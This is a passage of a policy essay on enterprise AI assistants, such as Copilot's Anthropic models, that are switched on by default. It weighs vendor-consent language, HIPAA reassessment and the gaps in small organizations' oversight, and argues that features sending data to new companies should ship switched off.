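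Opting out is easy for someone who has the right administrator role and knows about the change. Recognizing that there is a decision to make is harder, and outside advice can mislead. McCann (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, told compliance leads that they would not need to "conduct additional vendor assessments" for Anthropic. He was right that they didn't need a separate contract, but a hospital has to re-evaluate its safeguards under HIPAA when a new company starts receiving patient data. McCann also called the change a decision point, which seems inconsistent with having nothing to assess.

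Critics reply that a customer who doesn't object hasn't necessarily made a decision. Wortell, which sells Microsoft's products, told customers to make a conscious choice about OpenAI, including for which employees and on what conditions. Microsoft can answer legally that customers consent to future subprocessors when they accept the addendum. In the April 2025 version, however, that consent covered "certain limited or ancillary services", and running the model that answers a lawyer's question is more central than that. However a court might interpret the wording, consent given in 2025 does not show that anyone at the firm considered Anthropic.

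The critics' other claim, that small organizations have nobody watching, is plausible but poorly documented. The hospital survey doesn't single out small organizations, and the complaint from a small Google customer who couldn't find the switch for Gemini is one person's account. Suppliers could provide much better evidence. GitHub's settings page counted the policies each customer had never configured, so GitHub could publish how many customers made a choice before a deadline and how many let it pass.

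But if nobody reviews the settings, a feature that is off by default also stays off without anyone deciding it should. A small firm may never set up Copilot's data loss prevention rules. It might also never turn on an approved assistant, and its staff would keep using free ones.

Whether a change is on by default should depend on what it does. Suppliers have good reason to turn on protections and minor improvements. They should leave a function off, as Microsoft did with Cowork, if it sends data to a new company or can act for a user. A clinic where nobody monitors updates would then keep the software it had approved, but would miss some useful features until an employee asked for them.
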